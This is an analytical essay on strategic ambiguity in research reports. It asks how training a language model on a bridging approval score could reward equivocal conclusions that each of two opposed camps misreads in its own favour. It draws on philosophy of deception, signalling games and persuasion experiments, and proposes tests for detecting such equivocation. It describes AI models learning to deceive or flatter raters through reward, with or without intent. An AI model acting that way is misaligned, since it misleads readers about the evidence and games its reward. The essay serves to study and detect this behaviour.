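*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) supplies part of what is missing. In standard logics for reasoning about several people's knowledge, everyone interprets every sentence the same way. Halpern and Kets give each person a separate interpretation. When someone announces a sentence $p$, person $i$ takes it to report an event $E_i$, which may differ from the event that person $j$ takes it to report. If $p$ is "context matters", camp A takes it to report that the language model weighs the circumstances of a request, and camp B takes it to report that nearby words trigger refusals.

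In one version of Halpern and Kets's logic, nobody realizes that other interpretations exist. Each camp then treats its own reading as common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This seems a good description of two camps that sign the same equivocal report. Halpern and Kets also consider a politician who knows that constituencies will understand a statement differently and that each will overlook the other's reading.

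They use this to revisit a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which implies that people who share a prior can't "agree to disagree", meaning that if their final opinions differ, those opinions can't be common knowledge. The result fails once interpretations can differ, even with a shared prior. But Halpern and Kets also prove that any model with ambiguity and a shared prior has an equivalent one with no ambiguity and different priors. Their companion paper, *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* (2014), shows more generally that a formula can hold in some model with ambiguity exactly when it can hold in some model without it. An observer who sees only what the camps believe may therefore be able to explain those beliefs without mentioning ambiguous wording, which is another reason to ask readers for restatements.

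Their logic takes the interpretations as given, so it doesn't explain why camp A's reading suits camp A. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, offer a mechanism in which readers first interpret an ambiguous signal according to what they already believe, then update on that interpretation as if it were the signal itself. They call this double updating and show that it can push the beliefs of people who see the same information further apart.

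A second equivocal report can move the camps further apart. If both read it as they read the first, camp A's confidence in H1 would rise from 92% to 98% and camp B's would fall from 8% to 2%. Two honest reports of independent experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4/3, would have moved camp A to 84% and camp B to 37%.

Readers may also fill gaps more generously for some authors than for others. In *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, Jensen starts from the psychological theory that voters perceive candidates they like as closer to their own position than they are, and candidates they dislike as further away. This gives a generally liked candidate a reason to be ambiguous. By analogy, an author whom both camps respect would gain most from equivocating, and one whom camp B distrusts might lose by it.

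### How ambiguous theories prosper

Scientists can benefit from an ambiguous claim long after publishing it, because they can reinterpret it as new results come in. *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* (Frankenhuis, Panchanathan and Smaldino, 2023) describes two ways of doing this. In theory stretching, scientists interpret the claim more broadly to include data it didn't originally cover. In post-hoc precision, they interpret it more narrowly so that it seems to have predicted exactly what happened.

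Their example of post-hoc precision is a claim that people in neighbourhoods with "variable" resources act more impulsively. If the data support the claim for resources that fluctuate over time but not for resources that differ from block to block, the scientist can write as if she had always meant fluctuation over time. The equivocal author could do the same with the refusal experiment. If the language model complies with harmful requests that lack the usual cues, she can say that "generalization" meant only generalization to similar wording. If it also starts refusing harmless questions about fireworks, she can stretch "the role of context" to cover that.

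Either move makes the evidence for the original claim look stronger than it is. Frankenhuis and colleagues object to revising a claim without saying so. They accept open revision, since that is how people learn from data, and they think ambiguity may be unavoidable, even useful, when a field is young and nobody knows which distinctions matter. Researchers can make unannounced revisions harder by committing in advance to which outcomes of a study would count for and against their hypothesis.

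Frankenhuis and colleagues suspect that reviewers often engage in "RAPPing", Smaldino's term for "rewarding ambiguity and penalizing precision". A grant panel may attack the sample size in one proposal and pass another that doesn't state one. Precise authors give reviewers more to criticise, and there is some evidence that grant reviewers give negative information more weight than positive.

As a remedy, they offer six questions for evaluators to ask about theories and hypotheses. The questions are also informative when applied to the two conclusions of the refusal experiment.

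| Question | Honest conclusion | Equivocal conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Is each term clearly defined? | Partly: the author describes H1 and H2 but doesn't list the "usual cues" | No |
| Are the relations between terms specified? | Yes: she states what each hypothesis predicts | No |
| Are all assumptions explicit? | No: she doesn't say how many cues survived the rewording | No |
| Has the theory been formalized? | No, though she could give a likelihood ratio | No |
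| Is the scope well specified? | Mostly: the claim concerns this result and names one further test | No |
| Is the theory consistent across papers? | One text can't show this | One text can't show this |

The honest conclusion does better but not perfectly, and its unstated assumption about surviving cues is the one that could drive the camps apart. Frankenhuis and colleagues don't require a "yes" to every question, and they present the list as an untested suggestion. When they tried it on a published hypothesis, that groups produce better results if their members are "individuated", every answer was "no". The list has no question about whether the evidence supports the claim, which is an important gap for present purposes because an author could define her terms carefully, declare H1 proven, and still do well.

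Their paper ends with a small mathematical model of why ambiguity spreads. In the model, scientists choose between a low-ambiguity strategy (L), testing precise hypotheses derived from formal models, and a high-ambiguity strategy (H).

- A low-ambiguity researcher gets a useful, repeatable result with probability $p$ and earns credit of 1 for it. Otherwise she earns nothing.
- A high-ambiguity researcher earns an expected credit of $q$, between 0 and 1. Her work is worth less than a precise success but more than a precise failure, because she can fit her theory to almost any finding.
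- The strategies cost $c_L$ and $c_H$ in time and resources, and precision costs more, so $c_L > c_H$.

The expected payoffs are $U_L = p - c_L$ and $U_H = q - c_H$. Precise work does better when $U_L > U_H$, which they rearrange as

$$\frac{p-q}{c_L-c_H} > 1.$$

If $p$ is smaller than $q$, ambiguous researchers do better than precise ones whatever the costs. They can also do better when precise work earns more credit. When $q = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$, an extra cost of 0.1 for precision gives a ratio of 2, and precise researchers do better. An extra cost of 0.3 lowers the ratio to 2/3, and ambiguous researchers do better, even though the community values their work less. Frankenhuis and colleagues conclude that a field can protect itself by scrutinizing ambiguous work more closely, which lowers $q$, or by reducing the cost of precise work.

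They call this a toy model, and much of the result is built into its assumptions. In particular, they assume that ambiguous work reliably earns credit, and don't derive this from how reviewers read. The model also compares only average payoffs, though they note that a run of failures can end a young researcher's career. If researchers are averse to that risk, ambiguity is more attractive than the inequality implies. Once scientists who earn more credit get more jobs and more imitators, selection favors the strategy with the higher average payoff, even if no one intends to be ambiguous.

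### Selection by a bridging score

For a language model, the difference between $c_L$ and $c_H$ may be nearly zero. The model can write an equivocal sentence about as easily as an honest one, and a reward based on approval usually doesn't penalize the extra work of finding out how evenly balanced the evidence is. If $c_L$ and $c_H$ are equal, precise writing wins only if it earns more credit than equivocal writing ($p > q$).

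Let the credit be a bridging score, the lower of the two camps' approval rates. The approval rates below are invented.

| Conclusion | Camp A approves | Camp B approves | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model learned to recognise harm" (a verdict for H1) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| The honest text | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.525 | 0.50 |
| The equivocal text | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.75 |

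If the reward were average approval, the partisan verdict would score slightly higher than the honest text. The bridging score reverses that order, as its designers intended, but the equivocal text scores highest under both rules.

Suppose a language model initially writes the honest conclusion 90% of the time, and the verdict and the equivocal conclusion 5% of the time each. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a text's share by its bridging score, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Real reinforcement learning is messier. After three rounds, the verdict has almost disappeared, 84% of the conclusions are honest and 16% are equivocal. A developer looking at this point might well think that the score was working. But the equivocal share rises to 59% after eight rounds and 88% after twelve.

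The receivers in Farrell and Gibbons's model would stop this. They know how the author's incentives shape her words, so they would discount the equivocal text as it became common. Human raters might also learn to discount it, but a reward model trained once on their earlier judgments won't unless the developers retrain it on new ones.

The outcome also depends on the assumed approval rates. With the other figures unchanged, the equivocal text loses as soon as either camp's approval of it drops below 50%. That could happen if enough members of camp B noticed that "the role of context" suited camp A just as well. Evidence from politics gives some reason to doubt that readers would notice. In experiments, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) found that ambiguity doesn't repel voters on average and may attract them. But researchers judging a conclusion in their own field may be harder to please than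 voters, and only measuring their approval can show whether 0.75 is realistic.

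## Whether equivocation learned from rewards is strategic without intent

If training spreads the phrase "the role of context" in the way just described, it may do so without anyone wanting an equivocal conclusion. Whether the result is strategic, or even deceptive, depends on what those words mean, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Aiming at a false belief

On the traditional view, deception requires an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the standard definition, that a deceiver intentionally causes a false belief that she knows or believes to be false. She can do this with a true statement, which philosophers call a palter, so an equivocal conclusion can be deceptive even if it is literally true.

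One of the entry's examples shows why many philosophers insist on intention. Steffi believes that Friday's talk is about David Lewis, the philosopher, and the Christians. She tells Paul that the talk is on "Lewis and the Christians", and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Her ambiguous words gave Paul a false belief, but it seems harsh to say that she deceived him. Some philosophers do say that, while others say only that she misled him, which they think a speaker can do unintentionally.

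An equivocal author differs from Steffi if she aims to produce a false belief, but it isn't obvious which one. She may not know whether H1 is true, but she knows that the result favours H1 only by a factor of 4/3. Camp A concludes that the result clearly favours H1 and camp B that it clearly favours H2, so both have a false belief about the evidence. If she chose her words to produce those beliefs, she deceived both camps, whichever hypothesis is true.

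Whether a language model can aim at anything is contentious. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that could apply to one. An outcome was an agent's reason for acting if the agent would have found an alternative action just as good had that action also brought about the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer had been going to pay anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have started the fire if something else had been about to destroy the car.

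The definition also covers means to an end. Suppose a model predicts how each camp will read "the role of context" and expects approval for that reason. If the honest text would also convince each camp that the author was on its side, it would win just as much approval, and the model would have no reason to prefer the equivocal text. By this definition, the model therefore intended the camps to misread the evidence.

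But a model may just have learned that certain phrases go with results of this kind. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers placed it in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent hadn't been trying to get the coin. In the same way, raters' approval could have shaped a model's phrasing without the model aiming at approval.

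Their behavioural version of the definition requires no access to the agent's beliefs. A tester guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance. A tester could likewise tell a model that both camps have agreed to endorse the paper whatever it concludes. If the model then switched to the honest conclusion, approval was probably part of its reason for equivocating.

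This method can give the wrong result, as another of their examples shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Telling a model that approval is guaranteed could also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to approval.

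The intentional view has the advantage of distinguishing Steffi from a con artist. But when two trained models write the same sentence for the same readers with the same effect, the view can classify one as strategic because it predicted the misreading and the other as not strategic because it was only following a habit. That may be the right result for judging the models, but it doesn't help the readers much.

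### Misleading signals that pay

Biologists use a broader concept of deception, because many animals that mislead others can't form intentions about beliefs. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, then eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed in 2010 that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and this benefits the sender. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain why benefit can take the place of intention. A definition of deception has to exclude accidents such as Steffi's. Requiring an intention excludes them, but so does requiring a process that reinforces the signal when it misleads, since the misleading then happens for a reason.

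The account fits reinforcement learning unusually well. A score benefits a model in the same way that food benefits the firefly's lineage, by making the behaviour that earned it more common. Fallis and Lewis use a simple evolutionary rule in which a signal spreads when it earns more than the sender's average. Under the invented bridging scores from the selection example, the equivocal text earns 0.75 and the model's initial output averages about 0.50, so training would reinforce the equivocal text even if the model had no representation of its readers.

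Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's general idea but think he got two details wrong, both of which matter here. Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state. Suppose there is a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. Your confidence in each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's rule, seeing the empty third cup misled you, even though you learned something. The same rule would count an honest report that ruled out H3 (the model refuses almost everything) as misleading, because it would raise readers' confidence in both H1 and H2. Fallis and Lewis instead count a signal as misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

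Even their version has to judge a report by what readers come to believe about the evidence, as the intentional view does. If H2 is true, the honest report of the refusal experiment makes both camps slightly less accurate about H2, because the result happens to favour H1. It would be absurd to call the report misleading for that reason. The honest report makes readers more accurate about the evidence, while the equivocal report makes both camps less accurate about it.

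The second mistake is to measure the sender's benefit against what she would have got if the receiver had known the truth, as Skyrms does. Fallis and Lewis construct a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, full disclosure would earn her nothing, and an uninformative signal would earn her 12. The misleading signal earns less than her average in that state, so it becomes rarer over time. If she sends it anyway, that may just be a mistake. An equivocal sentence could be a mistake in the same way if it pleased the raters more than the bare truth but less than most of what the model writes. Finding out whether training reinforces the sentence requires comparing it with the model's other drafts.

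Skyrms also suggested that deception must harm the receiver, though he didn't think much depended on this. Fallis and Lewis drop the condition because it would exclude white lies. Dropping it seems right for research too, since both camps may enjoy reading an equivocal conclusion.

A harder problem is that a misleading signal can stop misleading as it becomes common. Once males have adapted to the mimics, the mating signal correctly indicates that a female of one genus or the other is nearby. Fallis and Lewis reluctantly concluded that the mimic is then sneaky but not deceptive. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a different account of what signals mean, on which mimicry does mislead and deceive. On their earlier account, "the role of context" would deceive readers only while they expected it to mean something. If every reader knew that models write it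 whatever the data show, it would leave them uninformed but not deceived.

Other philosophers focus on the function of a behaviour. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, argue that deceptive states have the function of causing misinformation. Krstić similarly argues that a state is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead and it succeeds. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the idea to people, and points out that when someone's behaviour has the function of misleading, the victim's error is not an accident, even if nobody intended it.

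In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects that functional theories, particularly Skyrms's, classify some fully cooperative communication as deceptive. He treats a sender and receiver with partly different interests as jointly managing a channel that can't carry everything. A possible parallel in research is a short abstract that reports "undecided" when the full paper reports a ratio of 4/3. Some readers get a slightly wrong impression, but both they and the author benefit from the brevity.

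### Indifference to truth

Bullshit, as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described it, requires neither an aim of causing false beliefs nor a history of benefiting from them. His 1986 essay *On Bullshit* distinguishes a liar, who cares about the truth because she wants to hide it, from a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what she says is true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It cites a distinction between "soft" bullshit, which is mere indifference to truth, and "hard" bullshit, which also misleads the audience about the speaker's motives. A model that writes "the role of context" only out of habit could be producing the soft kind.

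Some critics reply that a model has no beliefs, so the only intentions that count are its designers'. Liang and colleagues speak instead of a model's "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritizes, and its "effective belief", meaning how it represents reality internally. They measure indifference with a Bullshit Index:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a statement when answering a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if it asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$ over many statements. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because its claims depend on its beliefs just as closely, but in reverse. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1.

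The index is hard to apply to equivocation because somebody has to decide what the model claimed. If the statement is "the result favours H1", a reader from camp A would record that the equivocal author asserted it, and a reader from camp B would record that she denied it. The index would then depend on which reader recorded the claim.

Frankfurt's concept also fits some equivocal authors better than others. An author who writes "the role of context" whether the data favour H1, H2 or neither is indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense. Another author might report clear results clearly, equivocate only when the evidence is undecided, and take care never to write anything false. She cares about the truth up to a point, but she still leaves both camps with a wrong idea of the evidence. An author who ends every paper with "more research is needed" may be indifferent without gaining anybody's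 approval. Indifference describes some of the writing that approval might produce well, but it doesn't explain why the wording is there.

### Why selection alone is not enough

Frankenhuis and colleagues take a position close to the functional one when they write about social scientists. They say their discussion of strategic ambiguity "does not require intentional ambiguity", because incentives can also influence scientists who act in good faith. A researcher may know that she wants an influential theory without noticing how that wish affects her judgment of vague theories.

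This supports calling a model's equivocation strategic, but less directly than it seems to. Frankenhuis and colleagues define strategic ambiguity as the use of ambiguity to achieve self-interested goals, and their unwitting scientist still has goals, such as a successful career, while a trained model may have none. To apply their claim to a model, we have to substitute the reward for the goal, as Skyrms did for fireflies.

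One objection is that if equivocation is strategic because rewards taught it, then so is everything else a model learned from rewards, including spelling, writing in paragraphs and being polite. An honest conclusion would also be strategic if the model learned to give it because raters approved. The word would then not distinguish honest reports of undecided evidence from conclusions worded to please opposed camps.

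Under a better definition, equivocation is strategic if it won approval because different readers took different claims from it. Spelling doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the honest conclusion, since readers who approve of it can all understand it the same way. Some equivocal sentences don't meet it either. The equivocal conclusion has 20 words and the honest one has 55, so the raters may have liked the shorter text for its length. Its ambiguity would then be a by-product of brevity, as the loss of Alice's car was a by-product of Bob's fraud.

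An experimenter can check this by removing the ambiguity and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. One version of the equivocal conclusion would add "by context we mean the words around each request", and another would add "by context we mean who is asking and why". A third would add a sentence of similar length that leaves the ambiguity in place, in case raters merely dislike longer texts. Suppose the first addition lowers camp A's approval from 80% to 30% and leaves camp B's at 75%, while the second lowers camp B's to 25% and leaves camp A's at 80%. The bridging score then falls from 75% to 30% with the first addition and to 25% with the second, so most of it came from the double meaning. If neither addition changes approval, the raters were rewarding something other than the ambiguity.

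Under this definition, equivocation learned from rewards can be strategic without intent. "Strategic" is still a reasonable word for it because rewards favored the equivocal sentence for pleasing two opposed audiences, and a calculating author might have picked it for the same reason.

### Changing the panel, then the evidence

Developers may not know exactly what raters responded to, and they can't infer a model's intentions from its output, but they can observe what its wording depends on. An honest conclusion should change when the evidence changes but not when only the readers change, and a strategic one should do the opposite.

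For the refusal experiment, the developers could prepare three sets of results that differ only in the follow-up test, which uses harmful requests without the usual cues. In the first set, the refusing model refuses nearly all of these requests, which favours H1. In the second, nobody has run the test, so the hypotheses remain nearly tied. In the third, the model complies with nearly all of the requests, which favours H2. The developers would then train three copies of a writing model, one on approval from camp A, one on approval from camp B and one on the bridging score. Each copy would write a conclusion for each set.

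The table shows what two extreme authors might write.

| Evidence | Honest author, any panel | Strategic author, camp A's panel | Strategic author, both camps | Strategic author, camp B's panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours H1 | "It probably learned to recognise harm." | "It recognises harm." | "Context plays a role." | "It responds to cues." |
| Nearly tied | "Our data do not show which occurred." | "It recognises harm." | "Context plays a role." | "It responds to cues." |
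| Favours H2 | "It probably learned cues in the wording." | "It recognises harm." | "Context plays a role." | "It responds to cues." |

Real models would probably fall between these extremes. Honest authors also adjust their vocabulary to their readers, so the developers should compare what the texts claim. The same group of readers, drawn from both camps, should restate all nine conclusions. If the developers changed these readers along with the panel, they couldn't tell whether differences in the restatements came from the texts or from the readers.

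Liang and colleagues ran something like the second half of this test in a simulated shop. They kept the scenario fixed and varied whether the assistant's information indicated that a product had the feature a customer wanted, indicated that it didn't, or left the matter open. The assistant's claims followed that information less closely after training on user satisfaction.

Telling one finished model who its readers are would take less compute than retraining. This test would quickly expose a model that tailored its conclusions to the named readers, but not one with a fixed habit, which would write "the role of context" for anybody, just as the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level.

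Replacing a panel that is 60% camp A with one that is 40% camp A may not change the model's wording, because the equivocal sentence suits any mixture of the camps. The developers need panels drawn from a single camp, where a partisan verdict can score higher. Even then, both camps' panels might still prefer the equivocal text, and the wording wouldn't change with either the panel or the evidence. That would show that the model isn't reporting the evidence, but it wouldn't explain why.

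The careful author who equivocates only when the evidence is undecided would pass a crude version of the test, because her conclusions change with the results. Her dependence on the panel appears only in the middle row, so the developers should analyse each row separately rather than average them.

A model's wording can also depend on which panel's judgments it was trained on for good reasons. If camp B's raters know which cues survived the rewording and camp A's don't, a model trained on camp B's judgments may write more accurate conclusions. The panels should therefore have similar expertise and access to the same data. Even then, a difference between the trained copies would be a reason to look for equivocation or bias but wouldn't prove either.

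A second test is to ask the model directly which hypothesis the data favour, and by how much. If it answers "H1, but only slightly", or that the data don't decide, it could have written that in the paper. A model that can only repeat that context matters may have had nothing more definite to say. The tester can also ask again while posing as a member of each camp. Frankenhuis and colleagues describe the "motte-and-bailey" manoeuvre, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. A model does something similar, but with a different retreat for each questioner, if it tells camp A that "context" meant the purpose of a request and tells camp B that it meant the nearby words.

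The direct question has to be about the data, because a model could have other grounds for believing H1. A more serious problem is that training also shapes the answer. A model trained to sound decisive may invent a verdict when pressed, which wouldn't show that it held that view while writing. The question works best as a supplement to the panel test, since a model's private answers could be accurate while its published conclusions still followed the raters' preferences.

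### Blame and correction

Blame probably requires something like intent, or at least knowledge. It would be unfair to accuse a model of trying to fool camp B if it had no representation of camp B. The raters aren't obviously at fault either, if they read the sentence one way and agreed with it. A developer who has seen the panel test fail and keeps the same reward is in a different position, because she knows what that reward produces.

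Somebody can correct the text without settling any of this first. Steffi would tell Paul which Lewis she meant as soon as she noticed his mistake, without first working out whether she had deceived him. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) takes a similar approach to AI systems. To reduce risk, it focuses on whether a system regularly behaves in ways that we would treat as deceptive in a human, and leaves the system's beliefs and goals to an appendix. Frankenhuis and colleagues likewise object to undisclosed ambiguity whether or not the author intended it.

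Intent may still affect which correction works. If a model has only learned a stock phrase, penalizing the phrase might be enough. If it has learned to predict what each camp wants to hear, it will probably find another phrase with the same effect, and the developer will have to change which answers are rewarded.

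## Experiments on experts who gain from persuading

Experimenters who study human authors can set the authors' rewards and know exactly what they knew when they wrote. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) ran two such experiments to test whether people who gain from persuading prefer words to numbers. In both, a sender learned a quantity and reported it to a receiver, who then guessed the quantity.

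### A number or a phrase

For Study 1, Thaler and colleagues recruited 1,000 American adults online and made half senders and half receivers. Each sender saw on a slider bar what share of the balls in a box were red, and had to tell a receiver how likely the receiver was to draw a red one. Senders did this eight times, under incentives that varied at random. With aligned incentives, the sender was more likely to win a bonus if the receiver guessed accurately. With directional-high incentives, the sender was more likely to win if the receiver guessed high, and with directional-low incentives, if the receiver guessed low. Receivers always did best by guessing accurately.

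About half of the senders prepared two messages each time. They stated the chance as a percentage in one, and chose from 13 words and phrases, from "practically impossible" to "practically guaranteed", in the other. Then they said which they preferred to send. The computer followed this preference half the time and otherwise picked a message at random, so senders had a reason to take care over both.

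The senders in Study 2 were 145 social scientists, most of them in tenure-track jobs, and the receivers were 66 policymakers in five countries. Each researcher reported the effects found in two published studies, such as a 1.2 percentage point rise in health insurance enrolment caused by a letter. Some researchers had aligned incentives and the others did better if the policymaker guessed a large effect, so none had a reason to make an effect look small. Thaler and colleagues asked the second group to imagine that they were hoping for a government grant.

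| Choice offered | Chose the less precise format, aligned incentives | Chose it, directional incentives | Estimated rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: number or phrase | 14% | 35% (high), 40% (low) | 25 |
| Study 1: number or interval | 22% | 51% (high), 54% (low) | 30 |
| Study 2: number or phrase | 13% | 41% | 29 |

The table's middle row shows the remaining senders in Study 1, who chose between a number and a ten-point interval such as "between 55 and 65 percent". People may like phrases because, for instance, they seem friendlier or easier to understand. An interval has few of these attractions and differs from a single number mainly in being less precise. The similar rise with intervals therefore suggests that imprecision is enough to attract senders who want to persuade, although phrases could have some further appeal.

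Researchers with an incentive to persuade also chose words more often when the true effect was inconveniently small. Each additional percentage point in the true effect made them 2.3 percentage points less likely to choose words. The size of the effect made no detectable difference to the choices of researchers with aligned incentives.

### How far senders slanted their messages

To measure slant in a phrase, Thaler and colleagues needed to know what probability people took it to mean. They asked participants to give a probability for each phrase and paid for answers close to the average, which gave them a reason to report the common meaning. The median answer was 70% for "probable" and 55% for "possible".

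Most senders in Study 1 were reluctant to state a false number. Even with directional incentives, only about a quarter of the stated numbers were more than 3 points off in the direction that paid, compared with about half of the messages that used phrases. The numbers in that quarter were often far off, and on average directional-high incentives raised the stated number by 9.8 points and directional-low incentives lowered it by 10.7.

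The average slant was only slightly greater in words than in numbers, and that difference could be chance. Comparing the two messages from the same decision shows a clearer pattern. The sender slanted neither message in 48% of cases, both in 22%, only the words in 28%, and only the number in 2%. Some of the slant in the 28% may be unintentional, since a sender with 13 phrases to choose from can't always match the truth to within 3 points. But the senders who preferred to send words were also the ones who slanted their words more than their numbers, which the limited choice of phrases wouldn't explain.

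The researchers in Study 2 behaved similarly. An incentive to persuade raised the numbers they gave by 13% and the effects implied by their chosen phrases by 49%. They used little extreme language. The share of phrases no stronger than "modest" fell from 44% to 17%, and most of that share went to "considerable", "substantial" and similar phrases. Such words are hard to prove wrong because their meaning varies with context. When a separate group of 22 researchers put numbers on them, the median for "substantial" was 2 points in a study of savings accounts and 8 in a study of court summonses.

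An author writing up the refusal experiment for camp A may be in the same position. If she has calculated a likelihood ratio of 4/3, she would probably be unwilling to report a ratio of 4, but she might be comfortable writing that the result "supports" H1.

### What receivers believed

In Study 1, receivers guessed 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when she wanted a low one. Their average errors, in percentage points, were as follows.

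| Sender's incentives | Receiver saw a number | Receiver saw a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Directional | 12.9 | 26.1 |

Phrases made receivers somewhat less accurate even when the sender was trying to help. The much larger error in the bottom right corner isn't entirely due to the wording, because the senders who slanted most were also more likely to send words.

Half of the receivers knew which incentive their sender had, but this helped them little. They may have corrected slightly for slanted numbers, but there was no sign that they corrected for slanted words. Thaler and colleagues calculated that these receivers would have done better by moving every guess against the sender's interest, by about 6 points after a number and 16 after a phrase. Receivers did notice that verbal messages were less informative, rating 17% of them "very informative", compared with 72% of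 numeric ones. But they treated vague messages as noisy when they were also biased. If readers of research do the same, disclosing an author's interests won't protect them much.

The policymakers in Study 2 didn't know which incentive their researcher had. Their guesses were 22% higher when the researcher had an incentive to persuade them, but this estimate comes from only 129 guesses, and the true difference could plausibly be much smaller. It is unclear whether words persuaded them more than numbers, because only 57 of the guesses followed a message from such a researcher.

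### Plausible deniability

Thaler and colleagues explain these results by plausible deniability. If the true chance is 57%, a sender who writes "66%" has lied, but one who writes "probable" can claim that she meant 57%. Their model gives the sender a payoff of

$$u = \alpha a - \beta (a - \theta)^2 + \gamma \cdot \mathbf{1}(m_l \le \theta \le m_h).$$

Here $\theta$ is the truth, $a$ is the receiver's guess, and the message covers the range from $m_l$ to $m_h$, which is a single point if she states one number. The first term is her gain from a high guess. The second is her discomfort at leaving the receiver with a wrong answer, and the third is a bonus of $\gamma$ for any message that includes the truth.

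Suppose, using invented values, that $\theta$ is 57, $\alpha$ is 8, $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 20. The receiver believes any number he sees, and if he sees an interval, he is equally likely to guess any value inside it. If persuasion is measured relative to a guess of 57, the sender's average payoffs are as follows.

| Message | Persuasion | Receiver's error | Deniability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
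| "57%" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| "60%" | 24 | −9 | 0 | 15 |
| "between 55% and 65%" | 24 | −17.3 | 20 | 26.7 |

This sender wouldn't state a false number, since even the best one (61%) would earn her only 16. She prefers the interval because it shifts the receiver's guess as far as "60%" does while still containing the truth. If she didn't care about deniability, she would lie with a number, because the interval would only make the receiver's guess less predictable. Imprecision therefore appeals most to people with a moderate conscience, who won't lie outright but will let a reader be misled.

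Senders seem to have switched to words deliberately. Thaler and colleagues asked them when they would prefer words to numbers in real life, and 84% said they would prefer words to make lying easier. Senders who did better on a short numeracy test also switched to words more readily when they stood to gain from it, so trouble with percentages probably doesn't explain the switch.

"Deniability" may not be quite the right word, though. The exchanges were anonymous and happened only once, so no receiver could have accused a sender of lying. The sender may have wanted to think of herself as honest, or to look honest to the experimenters. Policymakers Lab's summary of *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* attributes the strategy to psychological discomfort with lying and recommends that experts report numbers alongside words. A language model may feel no such discomfort, but a reward that penalizes only checkable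 falsehoods could have the same effect as $\gamma$.

None of these senders had to please two camps. Each wanted the reader's guess to be either accurate or shifted in one known direction. A phrase such as "probable" could exaggerate the chance, but it wouldn't lead one reader to a high guess and another to a low one. An author who wants approval from both camps can't get it by reporting a number, even a false one, because a ratio of 4 would please camp A and annoy camp B, and a ratio of 1/4 would do the reverse. Such an author might be even more tempted to use words, but Thaler and colleagues didn't test this.

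### One message for two receivers

Battaglini and Makarov gave each sender two receivers. Their 48 participants, all Princeton students, played for money and changed groups and roles. A sender saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails", which didn't have to be true. Each receiver then chose one of two actions, hoping to pick the one that suited the result.

The students first played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds with two receivers who saw the same message. Each game with two receivers combined two of the earlier games, so Battaglini and Makarov could compare senders' private and public messages. The table gives the share of truthful messages in the five cases from the theory of two audiences. Where the theory predicts that messages carry no information, half of them should be true.

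| Case | Private, to receiver 1 | Private, to receiver 2 | Public | Prediction for public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 50% |

The most striking change came under mutual discipline, where senders told either receiver the truth only about half the time in private but told both the truth 94% of the time in public. Under subversion, senders were less truthful towards the first receiver when they also addressed a second whom they wanted to mislead, as the theory predicts. But they still told the truth far more often than it predicts, as people usually do in such experiments.

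Each percentage is based on 64 or 72 messages from the same small group of students, who always played the public games second. Practice may therefore account for some of the changes, but it wouldn't easily explain why truthfulness rose in some games and fell in another.

Receivers understood the public games less well. Under one-sided discipline, the sender's messages were true 92% of the time, yet receiver 2, whom she would have preferred to mislead, acted on them only 17% of the time and otherwise did the opposite. Battaglini and Makarov suspect that he focused on his own conflict with the sender and overlooked how the other receiver's presence discouraged her from lying. Such mistakes became rarer with experience. In research, camp B might distrust an honest paper because its author works with camp A, and the paper would then get a lower bridging score.

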